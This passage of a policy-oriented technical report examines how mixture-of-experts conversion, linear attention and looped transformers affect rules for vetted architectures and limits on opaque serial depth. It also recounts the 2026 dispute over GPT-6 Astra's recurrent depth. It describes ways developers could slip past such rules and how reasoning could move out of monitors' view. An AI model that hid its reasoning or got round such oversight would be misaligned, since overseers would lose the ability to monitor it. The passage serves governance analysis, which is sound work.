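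On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the dense model scored 65.3, the 64-expert version 66.2 and the eight-expert version 67.6. Converting the dense model to the 64-expert version took about an eighth of the compute used in the original pre-training. The eight-expert version took more, but less than a quarter, because doubling the feed-forward computation less than doubles the total. Both are under the European Commission's one-third threshold for a new model.

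Whether this pays depends on how long the dense model trained. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, fitted the loss of converted models to

$$L=A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E$$

where *D*₁ is the number of tokens before conversion, *D*₂ the number after it, and the other symbols are positive constants. More dense training lowers the starting loss but also shrinks the exponent on *D*₂, so the converted model improves more slowly. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained network are already near a good solution and have trouble specializing. For an eight-expert version of a 1-billion-parameter model, they put the break-even point at about 4 billion tokens. A mixture trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens would match one that had 4 billion before conversion and 4 billion after. The threshold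 falls as models grow.

Other developers have reached similar conclusions. *OLMoE* (2024) describes converting a dense 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of experts and training it on 610 billion more. The converted model initially outperformed a mixture trained from scratch but lost that lead, and it had to keep some of the dense model's settings, such as its initialization. Tao and colleagues cite this result as their reason for training mixtures from scratch.

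A developer could still use conversion to get around a rule. Someone free to choose would usually train a mixture directly, but a developer allowed to train only dense models will already have one to convert. Converting it adds perhaps an eighth to the compute already used, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents upcycling as a built-in feature of a standard training library. An inspector who checked the code again at release would find the router immediately.

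### Cutting a layer into experts

The other approach keeps the total number of parameters roughly the same but skips some of them for each token. *MoEfication* (2021) describes how to group neurons that tend to be active together, so that a few experts contain most of the neurons a given token activates.

*ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. It runs the dense model on 210 examples from 42 tasks and records which neurons respond. Neurons that respond to everything go into a shared expert, and a clustering algorithm sorts the rest into groups of equal size. In most current models, each neuron already has a learned "gate" vector that controls how strongly it responds. The average of these vectors within a group becomes the router's weights for that group.

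Splitting a trained model this way takes little compute but lowers its test scores considerably. When LLaMA3-8B skipped a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, its average on five tests fell from 72.8 to 60.4. A sparser version of Qwen2.5-7B, with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons active, averaged 63.5 on eight tests after training on another 200 billion tokens, against 72.5 for the original. Those 200 billion tokens are about 1% of the 18 trillion used to train the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and a similar share of the original 7-billion-parameter model's training data if it saw as much text.

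Zhao and colleagues also compared cutting with copying. The copied model's lead over a model trained from scratch faded, as in *OLMoE*, while the cut model stayed ahead. But the cut model came from a dense model with more than twice as many parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, so it started with the benefit of more computation.

In another variant, *MASKerade* (2026), all the experts in a layer share one frozen set of weights. Each expert is a learned mask that sets some of those weights to zero, and the router picks masks. A rule that defined experts as separate networks with their own parameters would not cover this design, even though its router selects computation for each token, as in other mixtures.

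Developers can also convert a mixture back into a dense model. Kim and colleagues kept eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, joined them, and trained the result on about 4 billion tokens to imitate the original. The dense model averaged 58.1% on five tests, compared with 79.7% for the mixture. A company that had to give up an unapproved mixture could save some of its investment this way, but far from all of it.

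### Balancing the load, in the recipe or in the router

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn. He and colleagues found that some experts then went completely unused and training stalled early. Of the two common remedies, one counts as a change to the training recipe and the other as a change to the architecture.

The older remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the usual form:

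$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here *f* is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, *P* is the average weight the router gives that expert, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one expert per token, *N* times the sum is 1 when the load is even and 4 when every token goes to one expert with full weight. The penalty is used only during training and is not part of the deployed graph.

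The newer remedy, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), adds a number called a bias to each expert's score before the router picks the top *k*. During training, the program repeatedly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The penalty can pull the weights away from what is best for predicting text, and this method avoids that. In tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, it gave better performance and a more even load.

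The penalty is clearly part of the training recipe. The bias is harder to classify. The deployed router adds it, but its value is set during training by a procedure that belongs to the recipe. DeepSeek-V3's biases stayed fixed for the last 500 billion tokens of training, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026). Many developers would want both remedies, and the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the bias with a small penalty.

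A rule that froze the architecture and left the recipe free would let a developer strengthen the penalty but not add the bias, for no safety reason. Recipe and architecture also affect each other. The title of the Muon paper indicates that a new optimizer, which is part of the recipe, can upset the balance in the first expert layer, and a developer may then want to fix the problem in the router.

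To check the balance, reviewers should count tokens per expert rather than rely on the penalty. Tao and colleagues describe a failure they call "Token Gerrymandering", in which the penalty falls while the load becomes less even.

### Which changes would need approval

The table applies the first three structural levels and the depth measure to five changes. Level 4 would allow all of them, since a mixture-of-experts transformer is still a transformer.

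| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a dense layer, all experts on | New | New, unless equivalent graphs count as one | Same | Unchanged |
| Add a router that selects experts | New | New, but disputable | New | A few steps per layer |
| Raise *N* from 64 to 128 | New | Same, if *N* counts as a size | Same | About one step per layer |
| Raise *k* from 8 to 16 | New | Same, if *k* counts as a size | Same | About one step per layer |
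| Replace the balancing penalty with a bias | New | New | Same, if all routers are one type | Almost unchanged |

The dispute at level 2 is whether a dense layer counts as a mixture of experts with *N* = 1. A softmax over a single score always gives 1, so a mixture with one expert is exactly a dense layer. A developer with an approved dense model could argue that going from 1 expert to 64 only changes a size. The same reasoning made shared key-value heads look like a size in Olmo 3. To block this argument, the rule would have to state that going from one expert to several introduces a new operation, choosing among experts.

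Developers can change *k* after training by editing one number, without changing any weights. Kim and colleagues changed *k* in a mixture that a dense model was learning to imitate. Using 16 experts instead of eight raised the dense model's average score by 0.7 points, but using all 128 lowered it by 1.6. This indirect evidence suggests that raising *k* in a finished model would not produce large hidden gains. An authority could reasonably approve a range for *k* and *N* in advance.

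Mixtures would fare better under a depth limit than under most structural rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a simple mixture-of-experts transformer with 11 billion active parameters and 91 billion in total. Its serial depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixtures likely have less serial depth than dense models.

The two models differ in more than their use of experts. The mixture had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of about 128,000 tokens. Redwood Research's formula for dense transformers gives a depth of 1,960 for a model with the mixture's layers, width and text length, and 3,936 for one with Gemma's, so these differences would roughly halve the depth even without experts.

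Splitting a layer does not by itself reduce depth. In the four-neuron example, adding the four contributions takes two steps, whether they are added together or first in two separate pairs. If mixtures are shallower in practice, that is probably because developers can add parameters by adding experts instead of layers. The two kinds of rule can still give different results for the same model. For example, Nvidia's conversion of Nemotron produced a new architecture at level 3 but barely changed the depth.

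Nvidia's 64-expert version had a validation loss 4.1% lower than the dense model trained on the same data. That improvement would count toward a limit on pre-training loss and would bring the conversion under MIRI's draft treaty.

Under change control, adding a balancing bias would probably not need a new approval, but officials would have to specify what an expert and a router may contain. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* requires in principle only that all experts share one input size and one output size, and it describes experts that are themselves mixtures with their own routers. An approval that broad would also permit an expert that ran its own layers in a loop. A narrower approval could limit each expert to a single feed-forward network, and the router to one matrix multiplication, a bias and the choice of the top *k*.

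## Attention variants, from softmax to linear attention and state-space models

Mixture-of-experts leaves a transformer's attention unchanged. Attention uses a lot of memory on long texts because the model stores the key and value of every earlier token in a key-value cache. A head with 128 entries in each key and value stores 256 numbers per token, or 256 million for a text of a million tokens. Developers have found many ways to shrink this cache. A chain of small changes to one equation connects these methods, although some look like small savings and others like a different kind of network.

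### From attention to a running state

For token *t*, ordinary (softmax) attention computes

$$\text{out}_t=\frac{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)\,v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

Linear attention replaces the exponential in softmax attention with φ(*q*)·φ(*k*), where the feature map φ turns each query or key into another vector. According to *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), some φ reproduces the exponential exactly, but its output is infinitely long. With any φ whose output is finite, the layer computes a different function from softmax attention.

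A closer approximation needs a longer vector. One choice of φ follows the series exp(*x*) ≈ 1 + *x* + *x*²/2. For keys with 128 entries, this takes 1 + 128 + 8,256 = 8,385 features, and the next term would add 357,760. *Expanding Attention* (2026) reports that these numbers are lower bounds, so better code can't reduce them.

Once the comparison is a product, the terms can be regrouped. Without the denominator, which many recent designs drop,

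$$\sum_{i\le t}\bigl(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\bigr)v_i=\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\Bigr)\phi(q_t)=S_t\,\phi(q_t),\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The sum in large brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a program can keep it as a running total *S*, called the state, and discard the old keys and values. This regrouping is exact, and *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) used it to express a transformer as a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one token to the next. *How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?* (2024) explains that designs that keep the denominator need only one more running total.

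Suppose three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and values 4, 10 and 6. The third token's query is (3, 1), and φ leaves vectors unchanged. Weighting each value by the dot product of its key and the query gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 + 3 × 6 = 40. The running state, which sums each key multiplied by its value, goes from (4, 0) to (4, 10) to (10, 10). Its dot product with the query is also 3 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40.

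If we ignore the scaling by √*d*, softmax attention gives the second token 6% of the total weight, while linear attention with its denominator gives it 14%. Softmax's exponential exaggerates the difference between good and poor matches, which helps a model pick one fact out of a long text.

### Decay and the delta rule

In the example, the first and third tokens have the same key, so the state adds their values together and can't separate them again. Later designs manage the state more carefully. One method multiplies the old state by a decay factor α between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

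$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

From here on, *k* and *q* stand for the vectors after φ is applied. Mamba-2, a state-space model, has this form. Researchers developed state-space models separately from attention, but the equation is linear attention with decay, and setting α to 1 removes the decay. A rule that banned state-space models by name would not cover the same layer if it were called linear attention.

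Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, which removes what the state already holds under a key before writing a new value there. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, give its update as

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\bigl(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\bigr)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the layer replaces. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a separate decay factor for each key feature instead of one for the whole state. If all these factors are equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

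With α at 1/2 and β at 1, the three tokens give:

| Design | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (4, 0) | (4, 10) | (10, 10) | 40 |
| With decay | (4, 0) | (2, 10) | (7, 5) | 26 |
| With the delta rule | (4, 0) | (4, 10) | (6, 10) | 28 |
| With both (Gated DeltaNet) | (4, 0) | (2, 10) | (6, 5) | 23 |

The delta rule replaces the 4 with the 6, while plain linear attention adds them.

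Only some of the steps from softmax attention to Kimi Delta Attention change what the layer computes:

| Step | Same function? |
|---|---|
| Write the exponential as an infinitely long feature map | Yes |
| Cut the feature map to a finite length | No |
| Replace the token-by-token comparison with a running state | Yes |
| Drop the denominator | No |
| Add decay | Only if α is always 1 |
| Add the delta rule | No |
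| Give each key feature its own decay | Only if all the factors are equal |

Switching from comparing tokens to updating a state changes the computation graph more than any other step, but it doesn't change the function. Developers train the same layer in a form that handles many tokens in parallel, then usually run the finished model in the form that updates a state. An inspector who compared the training graph with the deployed graph would find two designs unless the rule treated equivalent graphs as one.

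### Variants that keep the exponential

Four milder variants still compare queries with individual keys.

Grouped-query attention, as in the Olmo 3 example, lets several heads share keys and values. Copying the shared weights for each head converts it to ordinary attention with the same output. The reverse conversion loses information unless the heads already had identical keys and values.

Latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into a shorter vector. The cache still grows with the text, but more slowly.

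Sliding-window attention drops everything beyond a fixed distance, so it matches full attention only on texts that fit in the window.

Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but attends to only part of it. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes DeepSeek's version as used in a recent Moonshot model, where a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. A position the indexer skips for one token remains available for the next.

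Linear attention differs from these four because it mixes all earlier tokens into one state. A sliding window also has a fixed memory size, so that property doesn't distinguish linear attention. A state of 128 by 128 numbers takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. At the same head size, Olmo 3's window of 4,096 tokens takes 64 times as much, and the state for the 8,385-feature map is slightly larger than that window.

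### Converting a trained transformer

Linear attention uses queries, keys and values, as softmax attention does, so a developer can copy the trained matrices that produce them from the softmax layers into new linear-attention layers. The developer then trains each new layer to imitate the one it replaces, and finally trains the whole model to match the original's predictions, which is called distillation.

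*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) compares its conversions with earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. All the models in the table had every attention layer replaced.

| Conversion | Training tokens | Original's score | Converted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK (2024) | 3–5 billion | 41.8 | 24.2 |
| The Mamba in the Llama (2024) | 20 billion | 63.9 | 45.2 |
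| LoLCATs (2024) | 40 million | 66.6 | 23.8 |
| RADLADS (2025) | 350–700 million | 71.7 | 68.2 |

The last two 2024 methods did better when they kept some softmax attention. RADLADS needed less than 0.005% of the tokens used to train the original models. Converting a 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours on eight chips, and converting one with 72 billion parameters cost less than $2,000.

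The MMLU scores don't reflect a large loss on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5 at about 16,000 tokens, against 69.7 for the original. Goldstein and colleagues also converted a reasoning model and tested it on mathematics. Raising the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens improved the original's score from 41.4 to 59.9, but the converted model's only from 25.9 to 27.6.

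Keeping a few attention layers prevents much of this loss. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) kept a quarter of the attention layers, choosing those whose replacement hurt recall most relative to common-sense reasoning. The conversion used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the amount used in the original pre-training. On tests of finding a fact hidden in about 32,000 tokens, their converted Qwen3-1.7B averaged 94.1%, compared with 99.9% for the original and 2.0% for a RADLADS conversion that kept no attention layers. At about 128,000 tokens, helped by a new position encoding, the converted model scored 79.9%, compared with 38.6% for the original.

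However, Raje and colleagues found that a larger model from the same project averaged 6.4% on mathematics, while the model it was converted from averaged 58.5%. They attribute such failures to training on fixed texts. When a converted model generates its own text, a mistake enters its state and affects everything afterwards, and the model has not been trained to recover.

In one method for replacing attention layers, the converted model writes text and the original model scores every token. Researchers used it to replace 27 of the 36 attention layers in both Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B with Gated DeltaNet, using about 3 billion tokens for each model. Both converted models matched their originals on average in finding hidden facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In mathematics, the converted Qwen3-4B averaged 67.6%, compared with 81.1% for the original, and the converted MiMo-7B averaged 72.2%,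 compared with 77.3%. The converted models kept 87% and 94% of the originals' performance on common-sense tests.

Converting a trained model to another attention variant isn't necessarily easier when the variant's equations are closer to the original's. On one mathematics test, Qwen3-4B scored 96.4%, and the Gated DeltaNet version scored 92.0%. When Raje and colleagues instead put sliding windows of 256 tokens in the same share of layers, without distillation, the score was 17.4%. Converting MiMo-7B to latent attention gave 27.0%, even after 3 billion tokens of recovery training. The designs did not get the same training, so these comparisons are mostly evidence about conversion methods.

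The small amount of compute needed to convert a model is a serious problem for a rule on vetted architectures. Converting Nvidia's dense model to a mixture of experts took about an eighth of the original compute, while linearizing a model takes a tiny fraction of a percent of the original tokens. A developer could convert an approved transformer within days of its inspection and stay far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. The converted model would still lose some ability, and the best recent results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

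Conversion also makes the original model's safety tests less reliable as a guide. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behavior a model acquired in post-training, because the conversion uses pre-training-style text. An authority would therefore want to retest a converted model even if it considered the new attention harmless.

### What large models use

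Developers also train hybrids from scratch, and many keep about one full-attention layer in four. *Kimi Linear* reports that a hybrid with three linear layers for each full one outperformed full attention in training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens. The 80-billion-parameter *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) and Olmo Hybrid have the same ratio. AliceAI's developers chose Kimi Delta Attention over Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses, after the switch lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 also uses full attention in only a minority of its layers, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

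The largest open-weight example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. It has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, every fourth layer and the last layer use full attention. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each linear-attention head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix, however long the text is.

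Besides changing its attention, K3 lets its layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, instead of only adding to one running vector. Kimi (2026) attributes an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over K2 to the new structure, better data and better training combined.

Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, kept the 69 linear layers and replaced full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. So no layer in K3.1 Pro applies full attention to a long text, although the indexer still searches the whole text for positions to select. DeepSeek had added sparse attention to an existing model by continued training. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built hybrids but then returned to full attention, so the field hasn't settled on one design.

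A new linear-attention layer may differ from an old one by only a few lines of code, so these designs suit automated search. ASI-Arch (2025) was an AI-run search for new ones. AI systems also do some of the engineering that makes such layers practical. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run layers efficiently on a chip. A structural rule that treated every new decay factor or update as a new type of block would lead to very many applications.

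### Where a rule could draw the line

An inspector can count linear layers in a configuration file, so a rule could limit their share, for example by requiring full attention in at least a quarter of the layers. K3 would pass with 24 of 93, and K3.1 Pro would fail if sparse attention didn't count as full. But the main known benefit of full-attention layers is better recall, which is a capability and not a safeguard. The limit would make sense only if someone first showed that safety evidence from ordinary transformers depended on those layers.

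A limit on how much unreadable information a model carries between tokens would restrict the ordinary transformer most, even though such a limit might seem closer to the purpose of keeping reasoning readable. The transformer's key-value cache grows with each token and soon exceeds the fixed-size state of linear attention. With 128 entries per key and value, the cache is larger after 65 tokens.

The direction in which information can move matters more. In a standard hybrid, a layer's state passes only to the same layer at later tokens and, through that layer's output, to the layers above. A result can therefore return to lower layers only through a written token, as in an ordinary transformer. A design that sent the state to lower layers would need a new review.

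**Serial depth.** A state seems to create a long hidden chain, since each update starts from the previous one. Whether it does depends on whether the updates can run in parallel. With decay, each token turns the state *S* into α*S* + *b*, where *b* is the new information. Two updates in a row give

$$\alpha_2(\alpha_1 S+b_1)+b_2=(\alpha_2\alpha_1)S+(\alpha_2 b_1+b_2)$$

Two consecutive state updates in a Mamba model combine into one update of the same form. A circuit can therefore combine the updates for neighboring tokens in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, just as it can add a list of numbers. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 steps. For this reason, Redwood Research counts Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, even when developers run them one token at a time.

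The delta rule adds steps to each round, because combining two updates means multiplying two matrices. With 128-by-128 matrices, each multiplication takes one step for the products and seven for the sums, so seventeen rounds would take about 136 steps per layer. An entire layer of the 60-layer transformer considered earlier has a depth of 86. This count is rough, but it shows why Kimi-K3 has an unusually high depth per layer. Redwood Research thinks this extra depth is probably less concerning than the same depth from stacking more layers.

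Other recurrent designs don't allow this shortcut. If the decay factor depends on the state itself, or the layer applies a nonlinear function to the state between tokens, a circuit generally can't combine the updates in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how depth grows in a transformer and in a network whose recurrent blocks run in order:

$$\text{transformer: } O\bigl(L(\log T+\log D)\bigr),\qquad \text{recurrent: } O\bigl((L+T)\log D\bigr)$$

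*L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the width. *O* means that the formulas leave out constant factors. With 60 layers, 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192, the formulas give a depth of about 1,800 for the transformer and 1.7 million for the recurrent network. Applying the second formula to Kimi-K3 would greatly overstate its depth, because its updates can run in parallel.

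A rule could allow any layer whose update is linear in its state and whose coefficients are computed only from the current token's vector. This may be more useful than distinguishing attention from recurrence. Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention would all pass, and an examiner could check the condition from the code before training. The examiner would have to read the update and not just the layer's name, because a developer could make the decay depend on the previous state by changing one line of code.

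## Running the same layers more than once: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Gated DeltaNet and similar layers carry a state from one token to the next. A looped transformer instead sends each token's vector through the same block of layers several times before making a prediction, a technique engineers also call recurrent depth. In September 2026, a report that OpenAI had used this technique in GPT-6 Astra set off a public argument about whether this was acceptable.

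### How a loop works

Let *F* be the whole block of layers and *h*₀ the vectors that enter it. A model that makes *R* passes computes

$$h_r=F(h_{r-1}),\qquad r=1,\dots,R$$

and predicts the next token from the final result. An ordinary transformer makes one pass.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, runs its layers twice. As Raschka explains, the vectors go through all 22 layers in order, then through the same 22 again. The computation is as deep as a 44-layer model's, but the developers store the weights of only 22 layers. The loop still takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers, and each pass needs its own cache of keys and values because the vectors differ the second time.

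Looping helps with problems that take several steps. Suppose a model must name the capital of the country where someone was born. The block might find the country on the first pass and use the same weights to look up the capital on the second. An ordinary stack would have to store the facts about capitals in later layers than the facts about birthplaces. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much information the model stored but improved its multi-step mathematics. In a September 2026 study that matched computation per token, total weights and cache size, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

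A loop returns results to lower layers without writing a token, which an ordinary transformer can't do, but only a fixed number of times. If each pass keeps its own cache, a result from the last pass can reach the early passes at the next token only through the written text.

Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse. With a shared cache, an inspector would need to know which pass's keys and values the model kept. If the first pass at a new token could read entries the last pass had stored for earlier tokens, hidden results would feed back into the first pass at every token, and opaque serial depth would grow with the length of the text.

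The full-bandwidth transformer, a research design from August 2026, does this deliberately by mixing the previous token's final hidden vector into the next input. Redwood Research singles it out as one that could greatly increase opaque serial depth. People have called both this design and looped transformers "neuralese", but only the full-bandwidth transformer lets hidden reasoning continue through a whole text.

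### Is the loop count part of the architecture?

The table is based on the 60-layer design considered earlier, with vectors of width 8,192. It uses Redwood Research's depth formula, which gives 86 steps per layer, and counts only the weights inside the layers.

| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Weights | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass | 60 | 60 | 48 billion | 5,160 |
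| 120 separate layers | 120 | 120 | 97 billion | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, two passes | 60 | 120 | 48 billion | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, seven passes | 60 | 420 | 48 billion | 36,120 |

The last two designs can have the same weights and code and differ only in the number of passes. Someone could change that number after training, and going from six to seven would put the model over the example limit of 34,000.

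The result of applying a structural rule depends on how the inspector draws the graph. If the inspector draws every pass separately, the model is an ordinary 120-layer transformer in which layer 61 has the same weights as layer 1, layer 62 the same as layer 2, and so on. Level 2 allows any number of layers, so on this reading the design is not new. A developer could even classify the loop as part of the training recipe, since it only restricts which weights the 120 layers may have.

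The other way is to draw 60 layers with an arrow from the last back to the first. The original has no such arrow, so the design counts as new under level 2. But once an authority has approved the arrow, going from two passes to seven only changes a size. Level 3 allows the loop however the inspector draws it. Only level 1 forbids both the loop and the later increase, but it also forbids widening the vectors. Serial depth is the same for both drawings.

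The loop count also differs from most architectural settings in who chooses it. Nanbeige's developers treated it as a hyperparameter, much like the number of layers, and fixed it at two. They found that a third pass could improve performance, but not by enough to justify the computation, and that more passes made training slower and less stable.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose operator chooses how many times to run some of its layers. The model has two initial layers, a shared block of four layers that repeats, and two final layers. Training used a random number of passes through the block, averaging about 32, so the model can work with many different counts. With 8, 32 or 64 passes, for example, it runs 36, 132 or 260 layers per token. According to Raschka, scores on a common-sense test largely leveled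 off after about eight passes, while mathematics and coding scores improved with more. For the operator, the number of passes is a usage setting, like telling a model to reason for longer, except that nobody can read the extra reasoning.

In other designs, the number of passes is computed for each token as the model runs. The Universal Transformer (2018) computes a halting probability for each token after each pass and stops updating a token once its probabilities add up to a threshold. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses a router, like the one in a mixture-of-experts layer, to decide how many passes each token gets. An authority can approve only a maximum number of passes for such a model.

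A rule meant to limit hidden reasoning has to treat the loop count as architecture, whoever sets it. The highest count at which the model still works well is a better figure to use than the company's planned count or the software's maximum. The planned count is too low if the company can raise it the next day, and the software's maximum is too high because a model trained with only two passes may produce nonsense at seven. The highest workable count depends partly on the counts used in training, so the examiner would need to see part of the training recipe.

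For a model that runs only on a company's own computers, an approval could limit how many times the model repeats its layers and require the company to log the counts it uses. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can change the count. The authority would have to test those models at higher counts before release.

Converting an existing model to a looped one seems less attractive than converting its attention. Nanbeige's developers tried looping a pre-trained transformer, but training the looped design from scratch worked better. Another option is to copy trained layers into a deeper stack, but this no longer saves weights once the copies diverge.

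### The dispute in September 2026

On Tuesday, September 1, before OpenAI had released Astra, the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which reported that a technique used to improve Astra's performance would also make less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth and the source as an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

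Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, responded before OpenAI did. He wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop Redwood Research's measure of opaque serial depth, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

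Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on Wednesday. He blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race to build models that nobody could monitor. The only figure he gave was for the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, which he said was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He conceded that written reasoning was getting harder to monitor, but said the reasons did not depend on changes to the architecture. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI, when asked for more detail, referred him back to Pachocki's post.

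Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, answered that there was still a problem "even if OpenAI doesn't go further". Kahn reports that several safety experts had the same worry. They feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal, and that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think that looping made Astra itself harder to oversee.

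In a note responding to the report, Raschka argues that the alarm is misplaced. He calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" that reuses layers and does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model might write less because it can do more computation before each token, but so might a model with more layers. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two earlier OpenAI models, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet few people worry about Sol for that reason. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, which he attributes to a more capable model making fewer mistakes.

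Raschka is right that two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120. The comparison is weaker for future models. A company that wants ten times the depth from separate layers has to train and store ten times as many. With a loop, it can keep the same weights and increase the number of passes, if the model was trained with many passes. It would still pay about ten times as much to run the layers for each token, which gives it some reason to limit the passes. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes for similar reasons.

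### A red line that nobody had written down

Adler objected to OpenAI using this type of design at all, while Pachocki defended the amount of hidden computation it allowed. A ban on looped layers would forbid Astra if the press report was correct. A depth limit of at least twice GPT-4's depth would allow it if Pachocki's figure was correct. The report and the figure could both be correct, in which case the two rules would give opposite results.

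The limit on depth suits the goal of keeping reasoning readable better than a ban on loops does. The ban would forbid Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 44 layers per token, but allow Gemma 3 27B, which runs 62. But a depth limit answers Kokotajlo's objection only if its baseline stays fixed, as SALT II's did. If the baseline rose after each doubling, three doublings would allow an eightfold increase in depth.

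No agreement stated the red line, so nobody could settle the argument by consulting it. In July 2025, a paper by Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor written reasoning, publish test results, and weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions Pachocki's role in the paper. A developer could follow all of these recommendations and still choose to loop its model's layers. Weeks before the report on Astra, participants in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* were still debating what form a commitment should take.

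European rules were more formal but no better suited to this question. TNW reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on evaluations and safeguards by the time a model reaches the market. The sample answer on the code's separate documentation form, "a transformer architecture", would be accurate for Astra whether or not it runs the same layers more than once.

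Questions to companies can fail in the same way. A company that ran its layers twice could honestly have told METR that its models did not reason in neuralese, if it took "neuralese" to mean unlimited hidden reasoning. Asking how many layers a model runs per token, and what the highest loop count in training was, would leave less room for interpretation.

Outsiders also couldn't check Pachocki's figure, since OpenAI had published neither model's weights. The figure gives Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, and OpenAI left GPT-4's number of layers out of its 2023 technical report. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then have 200 separate layers, 100 layers run twice or 25 run eight times, and Pachocki's statement would be true in each case. Raschka likewise notes that the figure doesn't confirm a loop, because OpenAI might simply have added ordinary layers. On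 September 10, nine days after the report, Redwood Research proposed reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, which would at least have given outsiders a known baseline.

Even if the figure is right, Astra could do considerably more hidden reasoning than GPT-4 at a similar depth. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 6, 2026) lists better pre-training among the reasons OpenAI is finding monitoring harder.

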